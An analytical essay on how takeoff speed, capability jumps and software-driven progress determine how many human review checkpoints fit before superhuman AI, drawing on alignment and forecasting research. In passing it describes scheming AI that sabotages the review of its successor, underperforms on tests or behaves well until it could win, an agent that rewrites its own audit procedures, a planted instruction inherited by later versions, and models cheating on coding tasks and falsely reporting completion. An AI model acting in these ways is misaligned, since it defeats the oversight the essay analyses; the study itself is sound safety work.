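# Takeoff speed and the number of human checkpoints before superhuman AI

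## What is a human checkpoint, and what decides how many there are?

Step-by-step oversight is a strategy for keeping AI safe while AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. People examine each new system, with help from systems they already trust, before they let it help build the next one. A human checkpoint is one such examination, at a point where people can still stop or change what follows. The number of checkpoints between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it can be partly calculated from a few quantities.

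Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that the plan will work, but their paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describes it compactly. They number the systems from Agent 0 upwards. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Agent 0 then works with human researchers on ways of aligning Agent 1 (making it pursue the aims that its developers intend), and together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which joins the workforce that assesses Agent 2, and the process repeats up to a system of any power. The hope is that each agent is only a little more capable than the one before, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it.

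If this works, nobody needs a general theory of when a system may trust a successor smarter than itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for such a theory by modelling agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents. They found that an agent cannot formally trust that whatever it believes is true, a difficulty similar to those Gödel identified. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, added that an agent has to reason about a smarter successor abstractly, since if it could predict the successor's actions in detail it would already be as smart.

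In the undated essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano argued that stable self-improvement is not an especially important problem to solve in advance. In his view, an AI that reasons as well as people do and shares their values would weigh creating a successor like any other uncertain outcome, and ordinary testing can give fairly high confidence in each change. Earlier versions of a system can watch their successors operate. When a change raises productivity only slightly, the old system can consider the new one's arguments and judge its finished work. Christiano also thought it unlikely that one unforeseen situation would make several supervisory systems fail at once, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents that share weights, data and training methods tend to share mistakes too. If they are right, people have more reason to stay in the process, although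 human researchers also share biases.

The reason to check every system, and not just the last, is that faults can pass from one system to the next, just as trust does. If Agent 0 is scheming and the first assessment misses it, Agent 0 can sabotage the research on which the assessment of Agent 1 depends. As Bowkis and colleagues note in a footnote, each assessment therefore has to determine both whether the new agent is scheming and whether people will be able to assess that agent's own research well enough to judge the system after it.

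A small experiment shows that an AI system can pass a fault on to later versions of itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Hyperagents, a research system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second agent and its own procedure for rewriting. Two researchers, Roesner and Kohno, planted tasks that prompted the first agent to add a standing instruction to skip a routine security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean material. Because the fault was induced deliberately, the result shows that such a fault can persist but is little evidence of how often one would arise by itself. A reviewer who checked the system right after the round with the planted tasks would have had one new instruction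 to find, before any later version inherited it.

Conitzer (2026) points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that if nobody takes any further part after recursive self-improvement starts, the initial combination of systems either is aligned with humanity or is not. The whole process then has a single human checkpoint, before the first step.

### The terms

A *generation* is a new AI system that is more capable than the last and can help build the next one. Machine tools have generations in this sense, since a workshop can use one lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe. A system that writes better verse than its predecessor but can't help with AI research doesn't count as a new generation.

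A *checkpoint* is a human review that comes early enough for people to act on what it finds, as when a building inspector checks the foundations before the walls go up. Once the roof is on, the inspector's report may be just as accurate, but it is too late to change the foundations. *Review time* is the calendar time one checkpoint needs to reach a verdict worth acting on, which includes interpreting the test results as well as running the tests. The *gap* is the calendar time between one generation of AI and the next.

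*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to *far-superhuman* AI, meaning AI well beyond the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff speed refers to how long this transition takes. A faster takeoff covers the same gain in capability in less time. People disagree about whether a takeoff will happen. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration of AI research is possible but disagreed widely about how likely it is.

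Distance is usually measured in *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Toner and colleagues describe it as the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed training loss (a score of how badly a model predicts its training material). The two descriptions fit together because, if a new algorithm reaches the same loss with a third of the computation, each hour on the same chips does as much training as three hours did with the old one.

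A *tenfold step* is a tenfold rise in effective compute, also called one order of magnitude. Using ten times as many chips is one tenfold step, and so is using an algorithm that is ten times as efficient on the same chips. In a *software-driven takeoff*, nearly all the steps would come from better algorithms, as AI systems improved AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

Effective compute measures the inputs to a system, and equal steps in it don't necessarily produce equal gains in capability. A single step could include a *discontinuity*, a jump in capability much larger than the preceding trend would predict.

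### What makes a checkpoint real

Like building inspectors, reviewers of an AI system are useful only if they have access to it, enough time to examine it, some knowledge of what a sound system looks like, and the authority to halt the work.

Reviewers' access depends partly on records. Pu and colleagues ask that reviewers be able to identify what changed in a system and why someone accepted the change, and that they can still audit, correct or roll back the effects after changes have accumulated over several successors. Outsiders are badly placed to do this, and Toner and colleagues warn that faster research may widen the gap between the systems inside AI companies and the ones the public can use. They also expect automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read, and competition between companies to leave less time for reading them. The time a proper review takes needs to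 be measured.

Reviewers can understand a system well enough without foreseeing everything it will do. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers ran it without knowing what moves it would make, because they understood how it searched through possible continuations and so had good grounds for believing that it was trying to win. Such grounds are harder to find for a general-purpose AI. Bowkis and colleagues explain that researchers cannot safely give a possibly misaligned system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use proxies such as honesty tests. Researchers then have to judge how much the results reveal about how the system would behave if it could do serious harm, with no known correct answer to check that judgement against.

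Conitzer worries about people approving each step of a process they no longer understand because the AI argues that the step is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to fairly simple software in a job they know well, people will find it hard to push back when a superhuman AI vouches for a more superhuman one. This is an argument by analogy without measurements to support it, but it identifies a failure that the paperwork would not show.

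The standard answer is to have AI help with the oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that for sufficiently powerful systems its method "does not rely purely on human overseers" and also uses AI capabilities. The AI assistants then need checking too. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had completed such a task. They grant that many of these errors are relatively easy to catch at present, but they worry about later systems, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

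Reviewers also need the power to stop development, which they can lose under pressure from a deadline or a competitor. They can also lose it to the system under review because, as Pu and colleagues note, an AI that revises its own improvement process may also revise the procedures for auditing it or rolling it back. A review can end in formal approval even when the reviewers lack access, time, understanding or authority, so the number of formal approvals is an upper limit on the number of checkpoints.

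### The bookkeeping

Let $D$ be the distance from human-level to far-superhuman AI in tenfold steps, $s$ the number of tenfold steps that one generation covers, $T$ the duration of the takeoff and $R$ the review time. The number of checkpoints $n$ and the average gap $g$ are then

$$n = \frac{D}{s}, \qquad g = \frac{T}{n}.$$

Step-by-step oversight can work unaided, meaning without anyone deliberately slowing the takeoff, only where $g \ge R$.

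If reaching superhuman AI takes a millionfold rise in effective compute (six tenfold steps), each generation covers one step, and the takeoff lasts two years with a constant gap between generations, then there are six generations, six checkpoints and a gap of four months. These are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, not a forecast. The count leaves out the human-level system at the start, the equivalent of Agent 0, which people can examine before the takeoff begins.

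If each of the six reviews takes three months, they all fit within the two-year takeoff. If each takes six months, they need three years, so people would have to lengthen the takeoff by a year, leave some generations unreviewed, or hold only four reviews, each covering one and a half tenfold steps.

Even a three-month review can delay the next generation when the gap between generations is four months. Under the strategy, a new generation is not allowed to help build the next until its review ends, so it contributes for only one month of the four. If the four-month gap assumed its help from the first day, the next generation will be late unless the previous, already trusted generation can keep up the pace by itself. The condition $g \ge R$ is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient. The average gap can also be misleading, because if gaps shorten as AI improves, the most capable systems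 get the shortest reviews.

Smaller generations do not buy more time. The product of $n$ and $g$ is always $T$, so slicing the same distance more finely gives more checkpoints with proportionally less time for each. Christiano offers a useful lower size for a slice. Against talk of "billions" of self-modifications, he notes that ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold, so that the changes that matter number in the "tens" at most. Thirty per cent is a large gain for any single change in machine learning, and his "efficiency" is not quite effective compute, but if the two are treated as the same, just under nine such improvements make one tenfold step. With the distance and duration of the example above, the size of a generation has these effects:

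| Gain per generation | Checkpoints | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold | 3 | 8 months |
| Tenfold | 6 | 4 months |
| 30% | about 53 | about 2 weeks |

If a generation is a hundredfold increase, reviewers have plenty of time but must judge a very large leap. If it is a 30% increase, the leap is small, as Bowkis and colleagues' plan requires, but reviewers have only two weeks.

### Why "generation" is a blurred word

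The number of checkpoints depends on how developers define a generation, and they have no agreed way to say where one ends and the next begins. The table uses a given size for each generation.

Public releases are the easiest thing to count, but they come too late. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at the leading companies often start using new models in their own work before release. One employee at the workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Researchers can therefore be using a model to build its successor before the public has access to it, so a review at launch happens after that work has begun. A model that a company never releases also counts as a generation if it is more capable than the last one and the company's researchers use it in their work.

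Counting training runs has a different problem, because a system can improve without a new run. Developers can train an existing model further or give it better tools, and Pu and colleagues describe systems that make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories and workflows as well as to the model itself. Each change may be slight, but together they can produce a system that has the same name as the one reviewers approved and differs from it a good deal. The Hyperagents fault arose this way, through an added instruction.

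Whether a system "builds" the next one is also a matter of degree. In October 2026, Conitzer was in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement (AI designing better AI, which designs better AI again) would be acceptable. The group soon found that it had to define the term. He writes that if the term covers cases where people still do some of the steps and AI speeds up the rest, recursive self-improvement seems to be happening already.

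One practical remedy is to collect small changes into a package and review it as a single generation. Christiano estimated that holding changes back until they add up to a 30% gain in productivity would slow development by less than 25%, and probably by much less. If developers could have had the full gain from the start but work at the old productivity throughout, they go at $1/1.3$, or 77%, of the speed they could have reached, which is a loss of 23%. If the gain would instead have grown gradually, and progress is proportional to productivity, the loss is about an eighth. These figures count only the gains that developers postpone while they assemble the package, so the time taken for review is an additional delay.

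## Do speed, sudden jumps and software-driven progress shrink the checkpoints in the same way?

People use "fast takeoff" for at least three things, and each affects the checkpoints differently. A quick takeoff has a short duration $T$, which shortens every gap between generations without changing the number of generations $n$. A discontinuity makes one generation cover several steps, so some intermediate generations never exist. Software-driven progress changes neither $T$ nor $n$ by itself, but it removes the wait for new chips and data centres, which would otherwise keep the gaps above a certain length.

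### Losing time and losing generations

Take the earlier example of six generations, one per tenfold step, with four-month gaps and three-month reviews. If everything goes four times as fast, there are still six generations, now a month apart. If instead the pace stays the same and one generation leaps three tenfold steps at once, the gaps remain four months long but only four generations exist. The combinations come out like this:

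| Takeoff | Generations | Gap | Three-month reviews that fit | Delay needed to review every generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and smooth | 6 | 4 months | 6 | none |
| Fast and smooth | 6 | 1 month | 2 | 12 months |
| Slow with one jump | 4 | 4 months | 4 | none |
| Fast with one jump | 4 | 1 month | 1 | 8 months |

A year's delay would allow time for all six reviews in the fast, smooth takeoff. In a takeoff with a jump, delay alone would not restore the two missing reviews, because there would be no intermediate system to examine. If the jump came from a much more efficient algorithm, developers could sometimes recreate the missing generations by training first with a hundredth of the chips and then with a tenth. But they would have to recognise the jump before the first full-size training run, and this would not work if capability itself rises abruptly at some level of effective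 compute.

When nobody delays anything, speed does much the same damage to the checkpoints as a jump. The two reviews that fit into the fast, smooth takeoff must together cover six steps, so each review team faces a system a thousand times beyond the last approved one.

Delay can also create a jump. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs OpenAI's reasoning without fully accepting it, describes how a moratorium on large training runs can create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could use for training but haven't. When the moratorium ends, they can use it all at once, making the next generation a larger step than usual. A pause for reviews would have the same effect unless developers also agreed to resume in steps of the old size.

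### The wait for chips

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy splits the effective compute of the largest training run into software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent. The factors multiply, so their growth rates add. His companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), cites an estimate that computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, better chips alone would take more than eight years to produce a tenfold step. The estimates it cites for algorithms, a doubling every 10 or 16 months, imply roughly three to four and a half years per step. Extra spending can raise effective compute faster than either, but only until one training run uses much of the world's supply of chips.

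In Davidson's simplest model, effective compute grows tenfold every two years when people do all the research. Once AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, he expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year, and perhaps a hundredfold. Each tenfold increase would then take between six and 17 months.

Software progress can speed up the most, because better code doesn't require new factories. Scott Alexander's post about the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, reproduces a sample calculation in which 100 million copies of a human-level system double the efficiency of AI software in about a month. If that rate lasted, a tenfold gain would take a little over three months. Sceptics expect the copies to run out of useful work until the next large training run finishes or the next chip factory opens, and models of software-driven progress differ mainly on how much such bottlenecks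 slow it. Even if no new chips are needed, a generation that requires a full training run can't arrive before that run ends, though changes to prompts, tools and memories can come sooner.

A takeoff that isn't software-driven can also avoid waiting for new factories. In Davidson's scenarios, a central cause of takeoffs shorter than a year is that developers move a larger fraction of existing chips into the largest training run. They can do this quickly, but only until there are no more chips to move.

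The source of progress also affects who notices a new generation. According to the essay on short timelines, AI development is easy to see for now because it takes so much computing power. A new data centre gives outsiders some warning that a larger system is coming. If progress comes from a better algorithm running on old chips, they get no such warning and may not know that a checkpoint is due.

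Counting generations of AI systems would miss a takeoff driven by hardware alone. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an essay from a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, describes an explosion in which AI systems design better chips, the chips run more copies of the systems, and the copies design better chips again. The total capacity of AI could then explode even if no single system became more capable. Reviewers who waited for a new model would have nothing to review, although overseeing a billion copies of an approved system may be very different from overseeing a thousand.

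### What the definitions of takeoff measure

The oldest statement of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), imagines a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He didn't specify how long the explosion would take or how many generations of machines it would involve. His condition applies to the first machine, so people have one checkpoint in this argument whether the explosion takes a week or a century.

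*The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes progress beyond human intelligence as a series of generations. It starts from a system more intelligent than any human and supposes that each system creates another that exceeds it by at least a fixed margin. This argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations, and he suggests 100 as an example. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, and far-superhuman meant a hundred times human intelligence, getting there would take 49 generations. If the gains instead shrank from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which Chalmers mentions as a way for the thesis to fail, intelligence would level off about 21% above where it started.

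Chalmers also treats the intelligence explosion as logically independent of a "speed explosion", in which faster computers make faster designers of computers. In his example combining the two, a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build one that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first successor takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the series adds up to endless generations within four years. Chalmers notes that infinitely many generations are physically impossible, but the gaps become too short for useful review after far fewer. After four successors, the next one is six weeks away, and the newest system is only 46% more intelligent than the original machine. The eighth successor, the first with more than double the original intelligence, arrives less than six days after the seventh.

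Even an endless series of generations can include only a handful that people have time to examine. The example also counts only the time needed to design each computer, not the time needed to manufacture it. If factories took six months per generation, the gaps would stop shrinking at six months.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the terms slow, moderate and fast takeoff. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is nearly the interval that matters for step-by-step oversight. But the moderate category is too wide to show how much time there would be between checkpoints. It includes both a three-month takeoff, in which six generations of AI would come two weeks apart, and a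 six-year takeoff, in which they would come a year apart.

In 2018 Christiano proposed an economic test of takeoff speed. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. He reasoned that very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI and should already change the world a great deal. On this view a slow takeoff brings the large effects of AI *earlier*, because weaker systems can be useful without waiting for a breakthrough. That is good for oversight, because people get experience with strong systems before the strongest ones exist. But the test puts no limit on what happens after the first one-year doubling.

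World output can also mislead in the other direction. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI part grows quickly and the rest doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that AI provides one unit of output out of 100 and grows tenfold every year while everything else stands still. Output goes from 100 to 109, then 199, then 1,099. The first one-year doubling begins when output is only about a tenth above its starting level, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI grew at the same rate throughout.

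Davidson's main measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could do it profitably within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess for the distance between these points is four tenfold steps, though about one to eight is plausible. At the human research pace of half a step a year, the takeoff would last eight years. AI's help with research shortens this to about five. Running the model over the range of uncertain inputs gives a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under ten months and a tenth over twelve years.

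This interval ends at human-level AI, where Bostrom's begins. Open Philanthropy's report puts the time from human-level AI to superintelligence at less than a year, mainly because human-level systems would multiply the research effort on software more than tenfold. In a three-year takeoff with four steps, a new generation arrives about every nine months until AI reaches human level. If six more tenfold steps remained after that, the generations would come less than two months apart.

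Different definitions of takeoff speed can give the same takeoff different labels. In one hypothetical case, AI becomes able to do a fifth of all cognitive work, and world output doubles over the next four years. Two years later AI can do all cognitive work, and six months after that it is far-superhuman. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test and a moderate one by Bostrom's definition. By Davidson's measure it lasts six years, twice his median. If six generations of AI are developed in the last six months, reviewers have a month for each.

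Alexander thinks "slow takeoff" is a misnomer for much the same reason, since progress can be gradual and still frighteningly fast. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that his own interval lasts less than a year even without a discontinuity. To estimate the number of checkpoints, we need to know how many months the interval after human level lasts and how many generations it contains, and none of these definitions gives both.

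### Whether to expect a jump

According to the summary in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Yudkowsky expects both an intelligence explosion and a jump around human level, while Christiano expects the explosion without the jump. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still thinks the world economy could double every few weeks or months. Growth that fast would leave people very little time between generations of AI, even without an explosion or a jump.

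Yudkowsky's side cites human evolution as evidence for sudden jumps. Alexander sees lemurs, gibbons and chimpanzees as variations on one kind of animal, followed by a species that could travel to the moon. If intelligence has thresholds like that, reviewers could learn little about a system just above one by examining a system just below it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, also thinks someone may find a new paradigm that works far better than deep learning, which would make extrapolations from effective compute irrelevant.

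Christiano replies to the evolutionary argument by pointing out that chimpanzees were not selected for technological ability. The jump came when selection began to favour abilities that it had barely favoured before. AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so a very large improvement that is easy to make should not go undiscovered for long. Davidson draws a different lesson from the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans have about three times as many synapses, and a model three times as large needs about ten times the training computation under the usual recipe. Even if progress is continuous, then, it's possible that only one tenfold increase in training computation, a single generation of models, separates AI that can do 20% of tasks from AI that can do all of them.

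*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* connects the question to how many breakthroughs remain. If there are only a few, the last one has to account for a large part of the remaining progress, whereas if there are a hundred, none of them matters much. The essay lists three main paradigms so far (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized advances. It also describes a missing-gears case, in which nearly everything is in place but does little until the last part arrives. A computer emulation of a human brain is an example, since 99% of an emulation presumably doesn't have 99% of the abilities. AI systems that learn from data have so far been useful at every stage of their improvement, which makes the emulation a poor guide to them. But this evidence covers only progress so far, and the missing-gears argument is about a threshold that may still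 be ahead.

In 2022, MIRI's Nate Soares described another kind of break, called the *sharp left turn*. He worries that capabilities generalise further than alignment. In every field, a system gets feedback when its beliefs are false or its plans are bad, so one that becomes good at reasoning in general will become good at many things nobody trained it to do. It gets no similar feedback on its aims, because slightly wrong aims don't make its predictions worse. Evolution, for example, selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented contraception once they became capable enough.

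If Soares is right, earlier reviews lose their value at the turn even when no generation is skipped. They would have approved systems that behaved well in familiar conditions, and the system after the turn would act in conditions where that behaviour no longer holds. Six checkpoints before the turn could then be worth less than one after it. The analogy with evolution is weak because evolution never examined the motives of early humans or adjusted them before letting the next generation go ahead, which is the purpose of a checkpoint. Soares and his critics disagree about whether such adjustments would survive the turn, and the analogy can't settle that question.

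Matthew Barnett, who has written in defence of continuous takeoff, defines it as one in which AI develops roughly as people would have predicted from past progress. He stresses that such a takeoff can be fast, that AI systems can improve AI during it, and that one project can end up far ahead of the others. It rules out a project suddenly building a system far beyond anything before it. Ruling out such jumps is the most valuable part of the gradual view for step-by-step oversight, which relies on small steps. As the essay on short timelines argues, continuity makes it more likely that people can use one generation to align the next, even if takeoff is relatively fast.

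### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for discontinuities in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including building height, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of explosives. The researchers expressed each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure that had been growing by two a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

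AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, caused by 63 events, in which a trend jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress at its previous rate. Of these, 39 were jumps of more than a century. Many of the trends were too irregular to extrapolate with confidence, and only 14 of the 39 larger jumps were clear departures from a well-formed trend. Ten events caused those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends studied. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate.

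The ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. The size of a jump can depend heavily on the trend used for comparison. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was already accelerating towards a limit, as warship sizes suggest. Some of the jumps also began a period of faster progress, which in a takeoff would shorten the later gaps as well.

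The investigation found little evidence of sudden jumps in AI itself. The rating of the best chess program showed no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system widely regarded as the start of the deep learning boom, though the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. Neither case provides much evidence about general-purpose systems.

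In the trends covered by the AI Impacts study, about 1.4% of new data points were large, clear discontinuities. If each of six generations in a takeoff is one data point, the chance of at least one such jump is about 8%. In trends that had at least one, the rate was 4.9% per point, which gives about 26%. I would not rely heavily on either figure, because the study's threshold of a century of progress is the wrong one here. In a two-year takeoff of six steps, a generation that leaps three steps makes only a year's worth of progress, far too little to count in the study, but it removes a third of the checkpoints. The record therefore gives some reason to doubt enormous jumps but almost no reason to doubt the smaller ones that would hurt oversight.

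Grace's account of how the jumps happened is more useful. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when a modified bomber crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been improving gradually for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly far enough. Someone tracking aircraft range could have seen the jump coming. The jump to intercontinental missiles was foreseeable in the same way, since any missile that can fly that far has to be very fast. Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight, and the first nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That jump came from newly discovered physics, a great deal of money and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material.

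The Atlantic flight is an encouraging example for reviewers because a sudden change in what an AI system can do may likewise rest on a gradual change in something measurable, such as the length of the tasks it completes without help. Reviewers could then add a checkpoint before the threshold if they are tracking the right quantity.

### Only one try?

Yudkowsky's best-known argument on this subject doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. He argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could do irreversible harm if its aims were wrong. With weaker systems, they can fail, learn and start again. But even if capability grows smoothly, some system must be the first that could defeat its overseers, and they can't practise on it in advance by surviving its failures.

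That is hard to deny, and small steps don't change it, but it's doubtful that people could know so little beforehand. When progress is smooth, the generation just before the critical one has nearly the same abilities and is usually built in much the same way. If it cheats on difficult tasks or reports work it hasn't done, reviewers can expect its successor to do the same, and they can correct the fault while mistakes are still recoverable. They can also examine the successor many times before giving it any real access.

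Scheming is the exception, and it's the one that Bowkis and colleagues' plan most needs to rule out. A system with hidden aims has reason to behave well while it would lose an open conflict, but not once it could win. Its behaviour can therefore reverse when its ability grows by only a few per cent, so one generation's good record is weak evidence about the next. A scheming system may also do worse on tests on purpose. Reviewers would need some evidence that doesn't rest on conduct, such as an understanding of what goes on inside the system.

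A takeoff with several dangerous generations of AI would also involve more than "one try", because each generation would be critical. If reviewers had an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, they would get six in a row right about 74% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, because an aligned generation makes the next review easier and a scheming one can sabotage it. The first critical review therefore deserves the most time, even if later systems are more capable.

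The critical line also depends on the defenders. A system that could defeat human overseers working alone might fail against the same people helped by trusted AI that is almost as capable. The gradual view is most persuasive here, because each trusted generation raises the ability that the next one would need to do irreversible harm. This help is useful only as far as the overseers can trust the AI, and a sudden jump removes much of the help. After a jump of three tenfold steps, the reviewers' best assistant has a thousandth of the effective compute of the system they must judge.

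## How long would a software-driven takeoff last, and how far would it go?

The time available for reviews in a software-driven takeoff depends on its duration $T$ and the distance $D$ it covers before progress fades. Nobody has observed such a takeoff, so estimates of $T$ and $D$ come from economists' models of technological progress, with inputs from the recent history of AI.

### The feedback loop

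Once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, better software enlarges the research workforce. If a new method halves the computation that an automated researcher needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce could be. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about half a million tokens in a run of up to eight hours. If that is a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, and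 it could be ten times too high or too low.

Improvements also get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. The returns to software research, $r$, measure which effect is stronger. Let $E$ be the total research effort that has ever gone into AI software and $S$ the software's efficiency. Each time $E$ doubles, $S$ doubles $r$ times, so in suitable units

$$S = E^{\,r}.$$

If AI does the research, each month adds an amount of effort proportional to the number of AI researchers, which is proportional to $S$. So $dE/dt = cS$ for some constant $c$. The percentage growth of $S$ is $r$ times the percentage growth of $E$, which gives

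$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{r}{E}\frac{dE}{dt} = rc\,\frac{S}{E} = rc\,S^{\,1-1/r}.$$

The last step uses $E = S^{1/r}$. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if $r$ is above 1, stays constant if $r$ is exactly 1, and falls if $r$ is below 1.

If $r$ is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software, and so the workforce, four times as large. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but four times as many researchers finish it in half the time. If $r$ is a half, doubling the effort enlarges the workforce by only about 40%, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

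This assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done each month. In practice they duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, adds a quantity $p$ to allow for this. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the workforce doubles. Forethought's median for $p$ is 0.3, so twice as many researchers would work only 23% faster. The exponent becomes $p(1-1/r)$. Progress still speeds up only if $r$ is above 1, but it does so much more gently:

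| $r$ | Time for each doubling of $S$, compared with the last, if $p=1$ | The same if $p=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | the same | the same |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3% shorter |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 14% shorter |

A constant $r$ above 1 would lead to infinite progress in a finite time. If $r$ is 1.2, $p$ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, infinitely many doublings would take about nine months in total. Real software must have a limit, so Forethought lowers $r$ by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at that limit.

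### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on. In the simulation, nobody pauses to understand what is happening, make the systems safe or assess legal risks, so the estimates of how long the takeoff lasts include no time for human checkpoints.

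The first input is how much faster software improves once these systems start work, compared with 2020 to 2024. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers' answers implied about 10 times when they were asked for a total, and about 28 times when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. A simple calculation treats chips and labour as equally important. Thinking 30 times as fast then multiplies progress by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 2.8 because some work is duplicated, for a total of about 15 times. Forethought chose a median below most of its estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have made many of the easy improvements already.

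The estimate of $r$ runs from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It starts from a measurement by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, of how quickly training became more efficient in image recognition. Forethought then makes five adjustments:

| Consideration | Running estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Epoch's measurement | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
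| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The computation available for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer try ideas on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software gets closer to its limit | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments nearly triple the measured value, and the downward ones divide the result by more than three. The final figure is close to Epoch's measurement only because these large corrections, several of which are matters of judgement, almost cancel out. The range is simply a factor of three above or below that figure. On the model's logarithmic scale, 58% of the range lies above 1, which is why Forethought puts the probability that progress speeds up after the initial boost at about 60%.

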